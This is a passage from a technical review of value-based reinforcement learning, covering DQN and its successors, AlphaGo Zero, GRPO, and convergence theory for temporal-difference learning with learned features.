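The fair comparison is between the 20-unit networks, and the gap between them is large. Tesauro estimated it at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. If anything, the test understated his network's strength, because the network had learned to play for gammons and the test counted only wins.

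Tesauro's explanation was that hill-climbing had failed to find any nonlinear structure. Pubeval consists of two linear functions of the raw board, one for races and one for everything else. A network with working hidden units should beat it, but the hill-climbed network could not even match it. He then repeated the hill-climbing experiment, reached 41% at best, and found that the weights were still very small when progress stopped.

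Small weights matter because they keep a hidden unit's response nearly linear. Each hidden unit computes 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the weighted sum of its inputs. Near s = 0, this curve is almost exactly the line 1/2 + s/4. At s = 0.2 the curve gives 0.5498 and the line 0.55, while at s = 4 they give 0.98 and 1.5. If s stays small in every hidden unit, each unit just passes on a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum of the inputs. A network with 20 such units therefore ranks moves as a network with no hidden units would. On this account, hill-climbing had stopped at the linear stage that Tesauro's networks had passed through, and a backgammon network at that stage can win 40% of the time against a competent program.

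Tesauro called this a working hypothesis, and the evidence for it is incomplete. He measured the weights in his own replication, not in Pollack and Blair's network. Beating Pubeval also doesn't prove that a network is nonlinear, because a better linear player may exist. The rise from 50.7% to 60.2% as the hidden layer grows is stronger evidence of nonlinearity, because extra hidden units add nothing to a network that behaves linearly. But the larger networks had also played more training games: about 50,000 with 10 hidden units, 100,000 with 20 and 200,000 with 40. Tesauro was unsure whether more games would have helped the smaller networks slightly or not at all.

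Pollack and Blair were right that moderate skill at backgammon is weak evidence of what a hidden layer has learned, since a nearly linear network may have reached it by trial and error. Their experiment did not show that a program could play as well as Tesauro's networks without TD learning. Later work using a different method suggests that this may be possible. In *GP-Gammon* (2005), the best of a population of evolved computer programs, which were not neural networks, won 58% of a 1,000-game match against Pubeval.

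## The record of deep Q-networks and the systems that followed

### After TD-Gammon

Tesauro doubted that a self-taught network would make the early progress in chess or Go that it had made in backgammon, and results over the next two decades supported him. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver wrote of "lingering disappointment" that several attempts had failed to repeat the result in othello, Go or chess. In the lecture *DQN and Atari Games*, Parr (2025) recalls that attempts in other domains often produced bad policies or weights that grew to infinity. Much of the field returned to linear value functions and worked on finding good features for them.

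NeuroChess, one of the chess attempts, shows what went wrong. In *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, Thrun trained an evaluation network by temporal differences. He judged the raw board a poor input because moving one piece can change a position's value enormously, while neural networks tend to give similar inputs similar outputs, so he used 175 hand-designed inputs instead. NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games (13%) against the public program GNU-Chess when both searched to the same depth, and 11 games when GNU-Chess searched twice as deep.

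Thrun found that TD learning is difficult in any long game. A network that values every position at 0 satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere except at the end of the game, so it has very little error to learn from. He multiplied the learning rate for final positions by 20 to keep the network from converging to that solution. NeuroChess also moved its queen to the centre of the board in the first few moves, which is usually a mistake. Most of its training positions came from grandmaster games, where a queen in the centre is usually safe and correlates with winning. The version that played this way had no hidden units, so the hidden layer did not cause the problem. More self-play eliminated the early queen moves but made training take much longer.

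Pollack and Blair pointed out in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* that, in games without dice, a program learning by self-play can keep playing the same few kinds of game and never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. Adding randomness to such games had not generally helped.

### Storing experience

A partial remedy for unstable learning already existed. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) trained simulated agents to find food and avoid enemies. Each step produced an experience consisting of the state, action, next state and reward. Ordinary TD learning uses each experience once and then discards it. Lin's agents stored their experiences and trained on them repeatedly, a method he called experience replay. They learned much faster, but their final performance was not clearly better.

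Lin saw that replay is riskier with a network than with a table, because updating one state's value also changes the values of others, and a run of bad experiences can lower values that were correct. He therefore replayed only actions that the current policy still had some chance of choosing. He also gave each action its own network, because with shared hidden units, learning about one action would change the values of the others, "no matter whether it is desired or not".

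Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, attributed slow and unreliable learning to the same kind of interference, and addressed it by retraining the network on all stored transitions. His method uses the current network to compute a target for every transition, keeps those targets fixed while training the network on them as an ordinary supervised problem, then recomputes the targets and repeats.

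The method learned to balance a simulated pole in all 50 repetitions when it was given 200 episodes of random pushing, about two minutes of simulated time. With 50 episodes, it succeeded in 23 of the 50. The task was easier than Anderson's because there was no track to run off and the pole counted as fallen only when it was horizontal, so we can't tell from these results how much better the method was than his.

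Lange and Riedmiller (2010), in *Deep Auto-Encoder Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to images in two stages. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer, and then learned values from the few numbers in that layer. The weakness is that reward does not influence what the autoencoder keeps. If a ball covers 4 pixels of a 7,056-pixel image, leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error, yet the ball may be all that matters for the score.

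### The deep Q-network

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network from pixels to action values. They argued that it might therefore learn features "directly relevant to discriminating action-values". This first deep Q-network (DQN) played seven Atari 2600 games. *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) presented a larger version, which is the one described below unless otherwise noted.

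The input was the last four frames that the agent had seen, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels. A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Four frames show its direction too, though they can still leave out other information about the game. The agent saw only every fourth frame of the game. In Space Invaders, the 2013 team found that this made the lasers invisible because of the rhythm at which they blink, so the network could not have learned to represent them. The team used every third frame for that game instead.

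Three convolutional layers come next. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every location of the image, so the filter responds to the same pattern anywhere on the screen. The first layer has 32 filters, each covering 8 × 8 pixels, and the other two have 64 each. A unit in the third layer depends on a patch of 36 × 36 pixels, less than a fifth of the screen. The next layer has 512 hidden units, each connected to every unit in the third convolutional layer, so it is the first layer that can relate a ball at the top of the screen to a paddle at the bottom. It holds about 1.6 million of the network's 1.7 million weights, and its activations are the φ(s) of the earlier sections.

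The output layer is linear, with one unit for each of the game's 4 to 18 actions, so Q(s,a) = φ(s)·w_a, where φ(s) is the output of the last hidden layer. All the actions share this hidden layer, a design Lin had avoided. Mnih and colleagues chose it for speed, because one pass through the network gives the values of all the actions. Later researchers studied this layer as the agent's representation of a state.

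Training reduces the squared error

(r + γ max Q(s′,a′; w⁻) − Q(s,a; w))²

where the maximum runs over next actions a′, w stands for all the weights of the network, and w⁻ is an older copy of them. The experiences come from a replay memory holding the most recent million, from which the program draws 32 at random for each update. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and an agent that has just started to prefer moving left sees mostly the left side of the screen. Random draws mix old and new situations, so the hidden units do not adapt to whatever happened in the last few seconds.

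The network that uses the old weights w⁻ is the target network. Without it, raising Q(s,a) also raises the target, because the next state looks almost the same and has much the same pattern. Suppose the error is 1, γ is 0.99, and the next state's best value rises by 0.9 for every increase of 1 in Q(s,a). Raising Q(s,a) by 1 then raises the target by 0.89, which leaves an error of 0.89. The target network keeps the target fixed until the program copies the new weights into it, every 10,000 updates. The 2013 algorithm had no target network. Parr describes replay and the target network as steps towards fitted Q-iteration, the family of methods to which Riedmiller's belongs. Neither replay nor the target network guarantees that learning will converge.

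The program also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that one learning rate would suit all games. As a result, a DQN's value does not estimate the score. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, bricks in the top rows are worth more points than those in the bottom rows, but every brick gives a reward of 1 in training, so the network is not directly trained to represent the difference.

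### Scores against people

In the 2013 tests, DQN averaged 168 points at Breakout, against 31 for an expert human player and 6 for the best of the earlier learning programs in the comparison. It also beat the human player at Pong and Enduro, but was far behind at Q*bert (1,952 against 18,900), Seaquest and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attributed these weaker results to the games' need for strategies over longer periods. The earlier learning programs used linear values with hand-made features, and some treated each of the console's 128 colours as a separate input. Since many games draw each type of object in its own colour, this was close to giving the program a map of the objects.

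The 2015 paper tested DQN on 49 games, training it from scratch on each for 50 million frames with the same architecture and training parameters. DQN outperformed the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them. On 29, it reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score, counting random play as zero, which was the paper's threshold for "human-level" performance. It scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before earning any.

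*Rainbow* (2017) combined six extensions of DQN and got better results from less experience. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, an agent had succeeded in 57 games by 2020, using a controller that adjusted how the agent learned in each one.

### Which parts mattered

The 2015 paper tested its own design on five games, switching replay and the target network off separately and together. It also replaced the deep network with a single linear layer from pixels to action values. These runs lasted 10 million frames. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, reproduces the scores:

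| Game | Linear, with replay and target network | Deep, with neither | Deep, target network only | Deep, replay only | Deep, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

In Breakout, replay accounts for most of the improvement. Lin had found that replay mainly made learning faster, but here the network learned almost nothing without it, at least in the time allowed. Seaquest is an exception, because the target network alone helped more there than replay alone.

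The linear agent had both replay and a target network, so the fair comparison is with the deep network in the last column, which also had both. In Breakout, the linear agent scored 3 and the deep network scored 317. Brunskill instead compares the linear agent with the deep network that had neither device, and remarks that a deep network by itself sometimes made things worse.

The gap is good evidence that the hidden layers do something a weighted sum of pixels cannot, but weaker evidence about what that is. The deep network had the same layers in all four conditions yet scored anywhere from 3 to 317, so the architecture alone does not produce the skill. The score of 3 has at least two possible explanations: the hidden layers may never have formed useful features, or they may have formed some while the outgoing weights kept changing too much to use them. Freezing the failed network's hidden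 layers and training a new output layer on top could distinguish the two, but the table does not include this test.

A high score also does not establish that the features had to be learned. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) returned to linear value functions with a fixed set of features, which recorded blobs of colour, the distances between pairs of them, and how those distances changed from one moment to the next. Their results were competitive with DQN's. They had chosen the features to imitate properties built into DQN's convolutional design, such as treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen. Much of DQN's success may therefore come from general assumptions about images rather than from concepts specific to each game, though the comparison does not show that DQN learned the same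 features.

Mnih and colleagues tracked one network's predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest. The value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit the enemy, and fell back once the enemy was gone. It clearly followed events in the game, but the same curve could come from a unit for "torpedo about to hit" or from many units that each responded to some accidental arrangement of pixels. The 2015 paper added a map of the hidden layer's responses to Space Invaders screens. Parr gives two reasons for caution about Atari scores in general: irrelevant graphics added to the screen can cause strange behaviour, and the agents may have partly memorised their games.

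### One network body for moves and values

The next success was in Go, one of the games where earlier results had been disappointing. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, which used separate networks to choose moves and to estimate the winner. AlphaGo's inputs still included hand-made features, such as whether a stone could escape a ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the board.

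The value network at first memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same target, the game's final result, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game. When trained on complete human games, it had a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. When Silver and colleagues trained it on one position from each of 30 million self-play games, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Replay had eased the same problem of correlated examples in Atari.

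AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, dropped the human games and the hand-made features. Its input was the current board position, the previous seven positions, and whose turn it was. A single deep convolutional network processed this input and fed two output branches, called heads. The policy head gave a probability p(a) for each move, and the value head gave a number v between −1 and 1 for the expected result.

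Before every move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each one followed a path of promising moves to a position it had not examined yet, had the network evaluate it, and passed v back along the path. Moves with a high average value, or a high p and few visits so far, got more of the later simulations. The share of visits each move received, π(a), was usually a better guide than the network's first impression, p(a). Training then adjusted all the weights to reduce

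(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is the game's final result. The first term pulls v towards the result and the second pulls p towards the outcome of the search. The value target contains no bootstrapping. TD-Gammon learned from its own next prediction, while AlphaGo Zero learned from who won.

AlphaZero (2018) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go, training a new network for each. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155 games and lost 6.

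Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by training networks on the same self-play games, with either a shared body or separate bodies for the policy and value function. The shared body predicted moves slightly less accurately but game results more accurately, and it made the program about 600 Elo points stronger. Part of the gain came from more efficient computation, but they considered it more important that the features had to serve two purposes. Interference, which worried Lin, remains a concern, however. Cobbe and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, found that on a set of video games, training the policy and value function in separate phases worked better than training one shared network on both at once.

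A policy network could treat two Go positions alike if they call for the same move, but a body shared with a value head also has to distinguish them if Black is winning in one and losing in the other. Finding a concept in the shared body, as later researchers did with human chess concepts in AlphaZero, does not show which head uses it, or whether either does. The formula V(s) = φ(s)·w also no longer applies to the shared layers. AlphaGo Zero's value head first reduces the body's 256 channels to one number per point of the board, then passes these numbers through 256 hidden units of its own. The value is a weighted sum of only those hidden units, passed through a squashing function, and the policy head does not receive them.

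Some of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength came from search. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played the move the network rated most probable. The lower rating was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion. The network's features therefore support strong play by themselves, but the most famous results came from the network and search together.

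### Agents with a learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to search, but MuZero (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) learns a model to use in their place. It turns an observation into a list of hidden activations and learns how each action changes them. The activations need not match the real state or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, because MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves from them. MuZero thus extends DQN's reliance on task-relevant features to the model used for search.

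The Dreamer agents, by contrast, are closer to Lange and Riedmiller's approach. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2025) describes a version that learned more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Its world model learns to reconstruct the agent's observations and predict rewards. A value network and a policy then learn from sequences generated by the model, but their errors do not change the model's features. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping the representation, performance depended mostly on reconstruction rather than on reward and value prediction. This is evidence against the idea that good features for control must come from value errors, though the small ball remains a hard case for any reconstruction method.

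### Value networks in 2025 and 2026

Many agents no longer choose actions by comparing their values. Parr named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the most popular method in the fall of 2025. PPO trains a policy directly, using a value network's predictions to assess each action. If the network predicted a return of 5 and the agent got 7, the action's advantage is 2, and PPO makes that action more likely. After training, the policy can choose actions without the value network.

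Learned values play a similar role in robotics. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a robot control model that improves with practice. A separate value network estimates how far the robot is from finishing its task. The company uses these estimates to label each recorded action as better or worse than predicted, and trains the policy to produce the better ones.

The use of value networks has declined most in language model training. In this setting, the state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward often comes only at the end, for instance when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. PPO needs a value network that is typically about as large as the language model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) removed this network by introducing group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples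 several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even those in sensible early steps of an answer that later went wrong. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. A model trained with GRPO has no value output, so there is no φ(s)·w to examine, although its activations may still carry information about whether an answer is going well.

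A value network could in principle do better by crediting individual steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that PPO's value networks were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps in mathematical reasoning. Tesauro's backgammon networks, by contrast, had ranked moves correctly even though their value estimates were poor. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, nevertheless used a value network to score 60 on a 2024 mathematics competition, while the best earlier method without one scored 50 from the same base model. They trained the value network on answers from a fixed policy before using it to guide learning. Without that preparation, the score fell to 11.

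## What has been proved about learning features from temporal differences

There was no proof that Tesauro's backgammon networks would converge. Mathematicians have since learned a lot about linear value functions with fixed features, but they know less about training that also changes the features.

### When the weights settle

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved the central result in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997). They considered an agent that follows one fixed policy and learns one weight for each of several fixed features. TD learning then converges with probability 1 if the agent learns from states as it visits them under that policy ("on-policy" data), it keeps returning to every state, no feature is a weighted sum of the others, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

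The proof treats learning as two alternating operations. The first replaces each state's value with the average of its TD target, r + γV(s′), which shrinks the difference between any two value functions to at most γ times its previous size. The features usually cannot express the result exactly, so the second operation replaces it with the closest function they can express. This never increases the difference if states are weighted by how often the policy visits them. With γ = 0.9, each round therefore reduces the distance to the final value function by at least a tenth.

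The value estimates that TD(λ) converges to may not be the best the features allow. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a conference paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, proves that their error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with those features. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 10 for λ = 0, 3.7 for the λ = 0.7 that Tesauro used, and 1 for λ = 1, where there is no bootstrapping.

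Convergence can fail when the agent updates states in other proportions. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate this with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised. There are two states and one feature, which is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so a weight w gives them values of w and 2w. All rewards are zero, and w = 0 is exactly right. The first state leads to the second. With γ = 0.9, the TD error in the first state is

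δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w

With a step size of 0.1, the update adds 0.08w to the weight, which multiplies it by 1.08. If the agent updates only the first state, the weight grows about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. Each update changes the second state's value by twice as much as the first's, so the target moves further than the first state's value does and the gap between them grows.

Updating the second state often enough prevents this. Suppose the second state nearly always leads back to itself. Its TD error is then about 0.9 × 2w − 2w = −0.2w, and because its feature is 2, an update there multiplies w by 0.96. One update in each state still makes the weight grow, since 1.08 × 0.96 is about 1.04. Two updates in the second state for every one in the first multiply the weight by about 0.995, so it shrinks towards zero. An agent that followed the policy would spend far more than twice as much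 time in the second state as in the first.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that, for any sampling frequencies chosen without regard to how the environment moves from state to state, TD learning diverges for some environment and some set of features. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, had published a counterexample with similar implications, along with methods that follow the true gradient of the squared TD error. Researchers now call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data (data whose state frequencies do not match the policy being evaluated) the "deadly triad". A deep Q-network has all three. Its target network slows the divergence in the two-state example but does not stop it. If the target stays at 1.8w while the agent trains on the first state, the weight approaches 1.8 times its old value before it is next copied to the target network.

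The convergence theorem also assumes that the policy never changes, but most agents change their policy as their value estimates improve. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves a weaker guarantee for two methods with linear value functions. Their weights stay within a bounded region but may oscillate there forever. Gordon identifies one of the two as the method used in TD-Gammon.

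### When the features can move

Letting the agent adjust its features can prevent divergence. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed the values in the two-state example to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and let TD learning adjust both w and u. When they sampled the two states equally often, the original version diverged, but the values in the new version grew at first and then returned to zero, the correct answer.

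With the numbers above, the change in the weight w, averaged over the two states, is proportional to w(0.4 + 0.3u − 0.2u²), and the change in u to w²(0.6 − 0.2u). At u = 0 the weight grows, and as it grows, it pushes u towards 3. Once u passes about 2.35, the first expression changes sign and the weight starts to shrink. At u = 3, the states' features are 4 and 5 instead of 1 and 2, so the second state's value is only 1.25 times the first's and bootstrapping from it does less harm.

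Adjustable features can also make temporal-difference learning diverge where it would have converged with fixed features. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a problem with three states, zero rewards and on-policy data, in which a single parameter controls all three values. As the parameter increases, the values spiral outward. Each Bellman target is slightly closer to the centre than the current values, but it is also rotated, and the point on the spiral nearest to the target is farther from the centre than the current values, so the parameter grows without limit. They called the example "somewhat contrived" and left open whether this could happen with a neural network.

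In a deep network, every layer changes at each update, so the overlap φ(A)·φ(B) no longer fully determines how an update at state A affects state B. For small steps, the change at B is proportional to the overlap between the two gradients, ∇Q(A)·∇Q(B). Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used a similar linear approximation to find when an update is guaranteed to reduce the largest error. The guarantee can fail when an update changes other states' values too much relative to the value it is meant to correct. In the two-state example, the first state's overlap with itself is 1 and its overlap with the second state is 2, so an update at the first state changes the second state's value twice as much as its own. Achiam and his co-authors used the analysis to design an algorithm that learned standard simulated control tasks without a target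 network, with results near or above the best at the time.

### How often deep Q-networks diverge

To measure how common the problem is in practice, Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They called any estimate beyond that bound "soft divergence".

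No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning, in which the network supplies its own targets. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, much as in the two-state example with the adjustable feature. The variants with a target network were the most stable.

Each part of the triad affected how often soft divergence occurred. With plain Q-learning, it occurred in 94% of runs when the agent bootstrapped after one step, but in 21% when it added up ten real rewards first. Replaying surprising experiences more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%.

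The rate was higher for larger networks (67%) than for small ones (53%). The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting larger networks to behave more like a table, with less unwanted spread between states. The larger networks still played better, but their extra hidden units evidently did not lead them to give each state a separate code.

Runs with unrealistic values generally played worse, but some plain Q-learning runs played reasonably well with values around 1,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues inferred that these networks had overestimated every action but still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Tesauro's backgammon networks had also ranked moves in roughly the right order despite errors in their values.

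### Errors that cross walls

A network can also converge to badly wrong values. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) trained value networks on an agent's random walks in two dimensions. In one layout, a wall separated two rooms and only the lower room contained a reward, so the true value was zero everywhere in the upper room. Some error next to the wall was to be expected, as with coarse coding.

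When Penedones and colleagues trained the network on complete returns (Monte Carlo training), the error stayed close to the wall. With TD learning, it spread through the upper room, because value estimates near the wall served as targets for positions further away. They called this "leakage propagation". The data were on-policy, so the deadly triad does not explain it.

They also derived the effect exactly for a row of states numbered 0, 1, 2, ..., where every true value is zero but the estimate at state 0 is held at α. Monte Carlo training leaves the other values at zero. TD learning converges to αrˢ at state s, where r depends on γ and on the chance of moving away from state 0. If that chance is 0.4, r is about 0.73 for γ = 0.9 and 0.96 for γ = 0.99. Ten steps from state 0, about 5% of the original error remains when γ = 0.9 and 64% when γ = 0.99. A value network trained with a discount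 factor close to 1, as DQN was, can therefore spread an error at one state to many others. A researcher might then attribute a high value in the upper room to a feature of that room, when it was caused by an error on the other side of the wall.

### The successor representation

The proofs about which features training favours rely on the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 to describe a state by its future. For a given policy, the successor representation of a state s lists, for every state s′, the expected discounted time that the agent will spend in s′ after starting from s, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) explain in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* that this list summarises everywhere the policy can lead.

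Suppose an agent cycles through three states, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. With γ = 0.9, the successor representation of state 1 is (3.69, 3.32, 2.99). The first entry is the sum of 1 for the current visit to state 1, 0.9³ for the next visit, and so on. If only state 3 gives a reward, of 1 per visit, the value of state 1 is 2.99. In general, the value of state 1 is the sum of each state's reward times the corresponding entry.

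In matrix form, let P be the table of transition probabilities under the policy, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. The successor representations form the rows of

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

and V = MR, where R lists the expected reward in each state. Each column of M is itself a value function, for a problem that gives a reward of 1 in a single state and nothing elsewhere.

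Two states with similar rows in M have similar values whatever the rewards are, because they lead to the same places after similar delays. Two positions on either side of a wall have different rows even though they are close on the map. If a network's features resembled M, they would avoid the blurring that affects coarse coding near walls. However, M depends on the policy, and it has one column per state, so a network has to compress it.

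### Which features fit the targets

*Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) studies the form of the compressed representation. In its model, a network gives each state d features, and a linear output layer uses them to predict several value functions at once. These extra predictions are called auxiliary tasks.

If the network trains on complete returns, the answer is simple. Arrange the true values in a table with one row per state and one column per prediction. The best d features are the table's top d singular vectors, meaning the d patterns over states whose weighted sums reproduce the table with the least squared error. Gradient descent can find them. (Any features that combine to give the same patterns do equally well.)

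For a network that predicts only one value function, V, the best single feature is V. A hidden layer with 512 units would satisfy the objective perfectly if every unit were a copy of V. When value networks learn richer features, something other than this objective must be the cause, perhaps the network's architecture, its initial weights, or the succession of different value functions that it fits during training.

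With TD learning, the target contains the next state's features, so it matters how features change as the agent moves. Le Lan and colleagues showed that TD learning tends towards features that the transition matrix preserves. A set of features is preserved if the expected features one step later are weighted sums of the present ones:

E[φ(s′)] = φ(s)B

for some fixed matrix B. The simplest case is a single feature whose expected next value is always λ times its present value. (This λ is an eigenvalue of P and has nothing to do with the λ in TD(λ).) Suppose that two rooms are joined by a narrow door, and a feature is 1 in one room and −1 in the other. The agent seldom changes rooms, so λ is close to 1. If the agent moves one square at a time on a chessboard, a feature that is 1 on black squares and −1 on white ones has λ = −1, because it reverses at every step.

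Under the theorem's assumptions, TD learning could rest at any preserved set of d features. All of these sets are unstable except those made up of the patterns with the largest λ, so a small disturbance pushes learning away from the others. TD learning thus favours the room feature over the chessboard feature. Le Lan and colleagues described the theorem as a step towards proving that learning either converges to the top patterns or diverges.

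The assumptions are strong. The policy is fixed, all states count equally, and the network predicts every column of M. The transition matrix has a full set of real eigenvectors. The output weights adjust instantly to their best values after every small change in the features. Each state's features change separately, like entries in a table.

A problem with two states shows that the two training methods can learn different features. From state A, the agent stays with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to B. From B, it stays with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to A. With γ = 0.9, the rows of M are (2.97, 7.03) for A and (1.41, 8.59) for B. If the network has only one feature, training on complete returns makes the feature's value in A about 0.87 times its value in B. TD learning makes the two values equal, so the feature does not distinguish A from B. This is because a feature with the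 same value in every state does not change as the agent moves, and so has λ = 1, the largest possible value.

When the probability of moving from any state to another equals that of moving back, the two methods favour the same features. Le Lan and colleagues simulated both learning rules on random 50-state problems, and the results matched these predictions. Neither kind of feature is always better. On a four-state problem with one feature, the TD features gave more accurate values when the agent then used TD learning to estimate values from them, and their advantage grew as the transitions became less symmetric.

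### A representation that never settles

The three-state cycle violates the assumption about real eigenvectors. Suppose that the network has two features, each written as a list of its values in states 1, 2 and 3. A constant, (1, 1, 1), is a good choice for the first, and the second could be (1, −1, 0). The agent moves from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1, so the second feature's expected next values are (−1, 0, 1). No weighted sum of the two features equals this. The last entry requires a weight of 1 on the constant, and the first two entries would then require different weights on the second feature, −2 and 1.

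Every other choice for the second feature fails in the same way. Each step around the cycle rotates the non-constant patterns by 120 degrees, so representing them takes two features, and representing the constant takes a third. When Le Lan and colleagues ran TD learning on this problem with two features, the representation kept rotating and never converged.

Le Lan and colleagues proved that all the representations the rotation passes through are equally good for learning a value function by TD, on average over random rewards, because the output weights can rotate to compensate. The features may therefore still be changing even when performance is stable. If someone labelled a hidden unit in such a network, the label could later become wrong even though the agent's predictions were as good as before.

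### What one update adds to a hidden layer

Le Lan and colleagues updated each state's features separately. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves results for neural networks with one hidden layer, where changing one hidden unit affects many states at once. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

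The networks learn in a family of problems constructed for the proof. Each observation x is a list of d numbers. Rewards and transitions depend on quadratic functions of x that the agent does not know, for example (u·x)² for some hidden direction u. No weighted sum of the raw inputs can express such a function. Each episode has H stages, and each stage has its own network. The hidden units start in pairs that are identical except for having opposite output weights, so every prediction is initially zero.

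Suppose that the target is high when x points along u, in either direction. By the backpropagation formula from the first section, a TD update then turns the input weights of a hidden unit with a positive output weight towards the line through u, and turns those of its twin, which has a negative output weight, away from it. The twins no longer cancel, and the remainder is roughly a quadratic function of x that is high along u. Li and colleagues proved that the change in the hidden weights moves the output in the direction of the quadratic part of the target, even with the output weights held at their initial values. The result requires enough data, enough hidden units, and a target with a strong enough quadratic part.

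They also measured the hidden layer's contribution by comparing a full update with one that changes only the output layer. Both started from the same weights and used the same data, targets and step size. The full update's response to the quadratic signal was 2(d + 1) times as large, or 22 times for observations with ten numbers, and its prediction error was strictly lower. This shows that training the hidden layer speeds up learning, but not that the network needed to change its random initial features, because training the output layer alone also moves the predictions in the right direction.

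Li and colleagues proved that the networks' prediction error falls exponentially with the number of updates, apart from sampling errors and an offset that is the same for both actions. The proof covers a narrower version of the family, with two actions and a reward that depends on the observation and action only at the last stage. The last network learns from real rewards. The error falls even though each earlier network learns from the next network's estimates while these are still inaccurate.

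The agent acts randomly while it learns, and if it always did so, both actions at every earlier stage would be worth exactly ½, so a feature would have no difference between them to represent. The maximum in the Q-learning target creates a difference. If the next stage's two actions have estimated values c + βg and c − βg, where g is a quadratic function of the next observation, the larger of the two is c + β|g|. Some next observations are therefore worth more than others, so it matters which action makes them more likely.

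The signal is very faint, though. In the simplest case that the theorem covers, with observations of four numbers, each stage further from the reward reduces the true difference between the actions at least 96-fold. That difference soon becomes smaller than any given level of error, so accurate predictions at the early stages do not by themselves show that the networks there have learned the right feature. The transitions are also unusual, because whatever the agent does, the probability density of any next observation stays within 12.5% of the uniform density.

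### Features that are good for only one policy

The values of a random policy can be the same in states where different actions are best. Lehnert and Littman (2019) give an example in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* of how this can prevent an agent from finding a better policy. A version with simple rewards has four states and two actions, a and b. In state A, action a leads to D and action b leads to C. In state B, action a leads to C and action b leads to D. State C gives a reward of 0.5 for either action, while state D gives 1 for a and 0 for b. Once the agent reaches C or D, it stays there forever.

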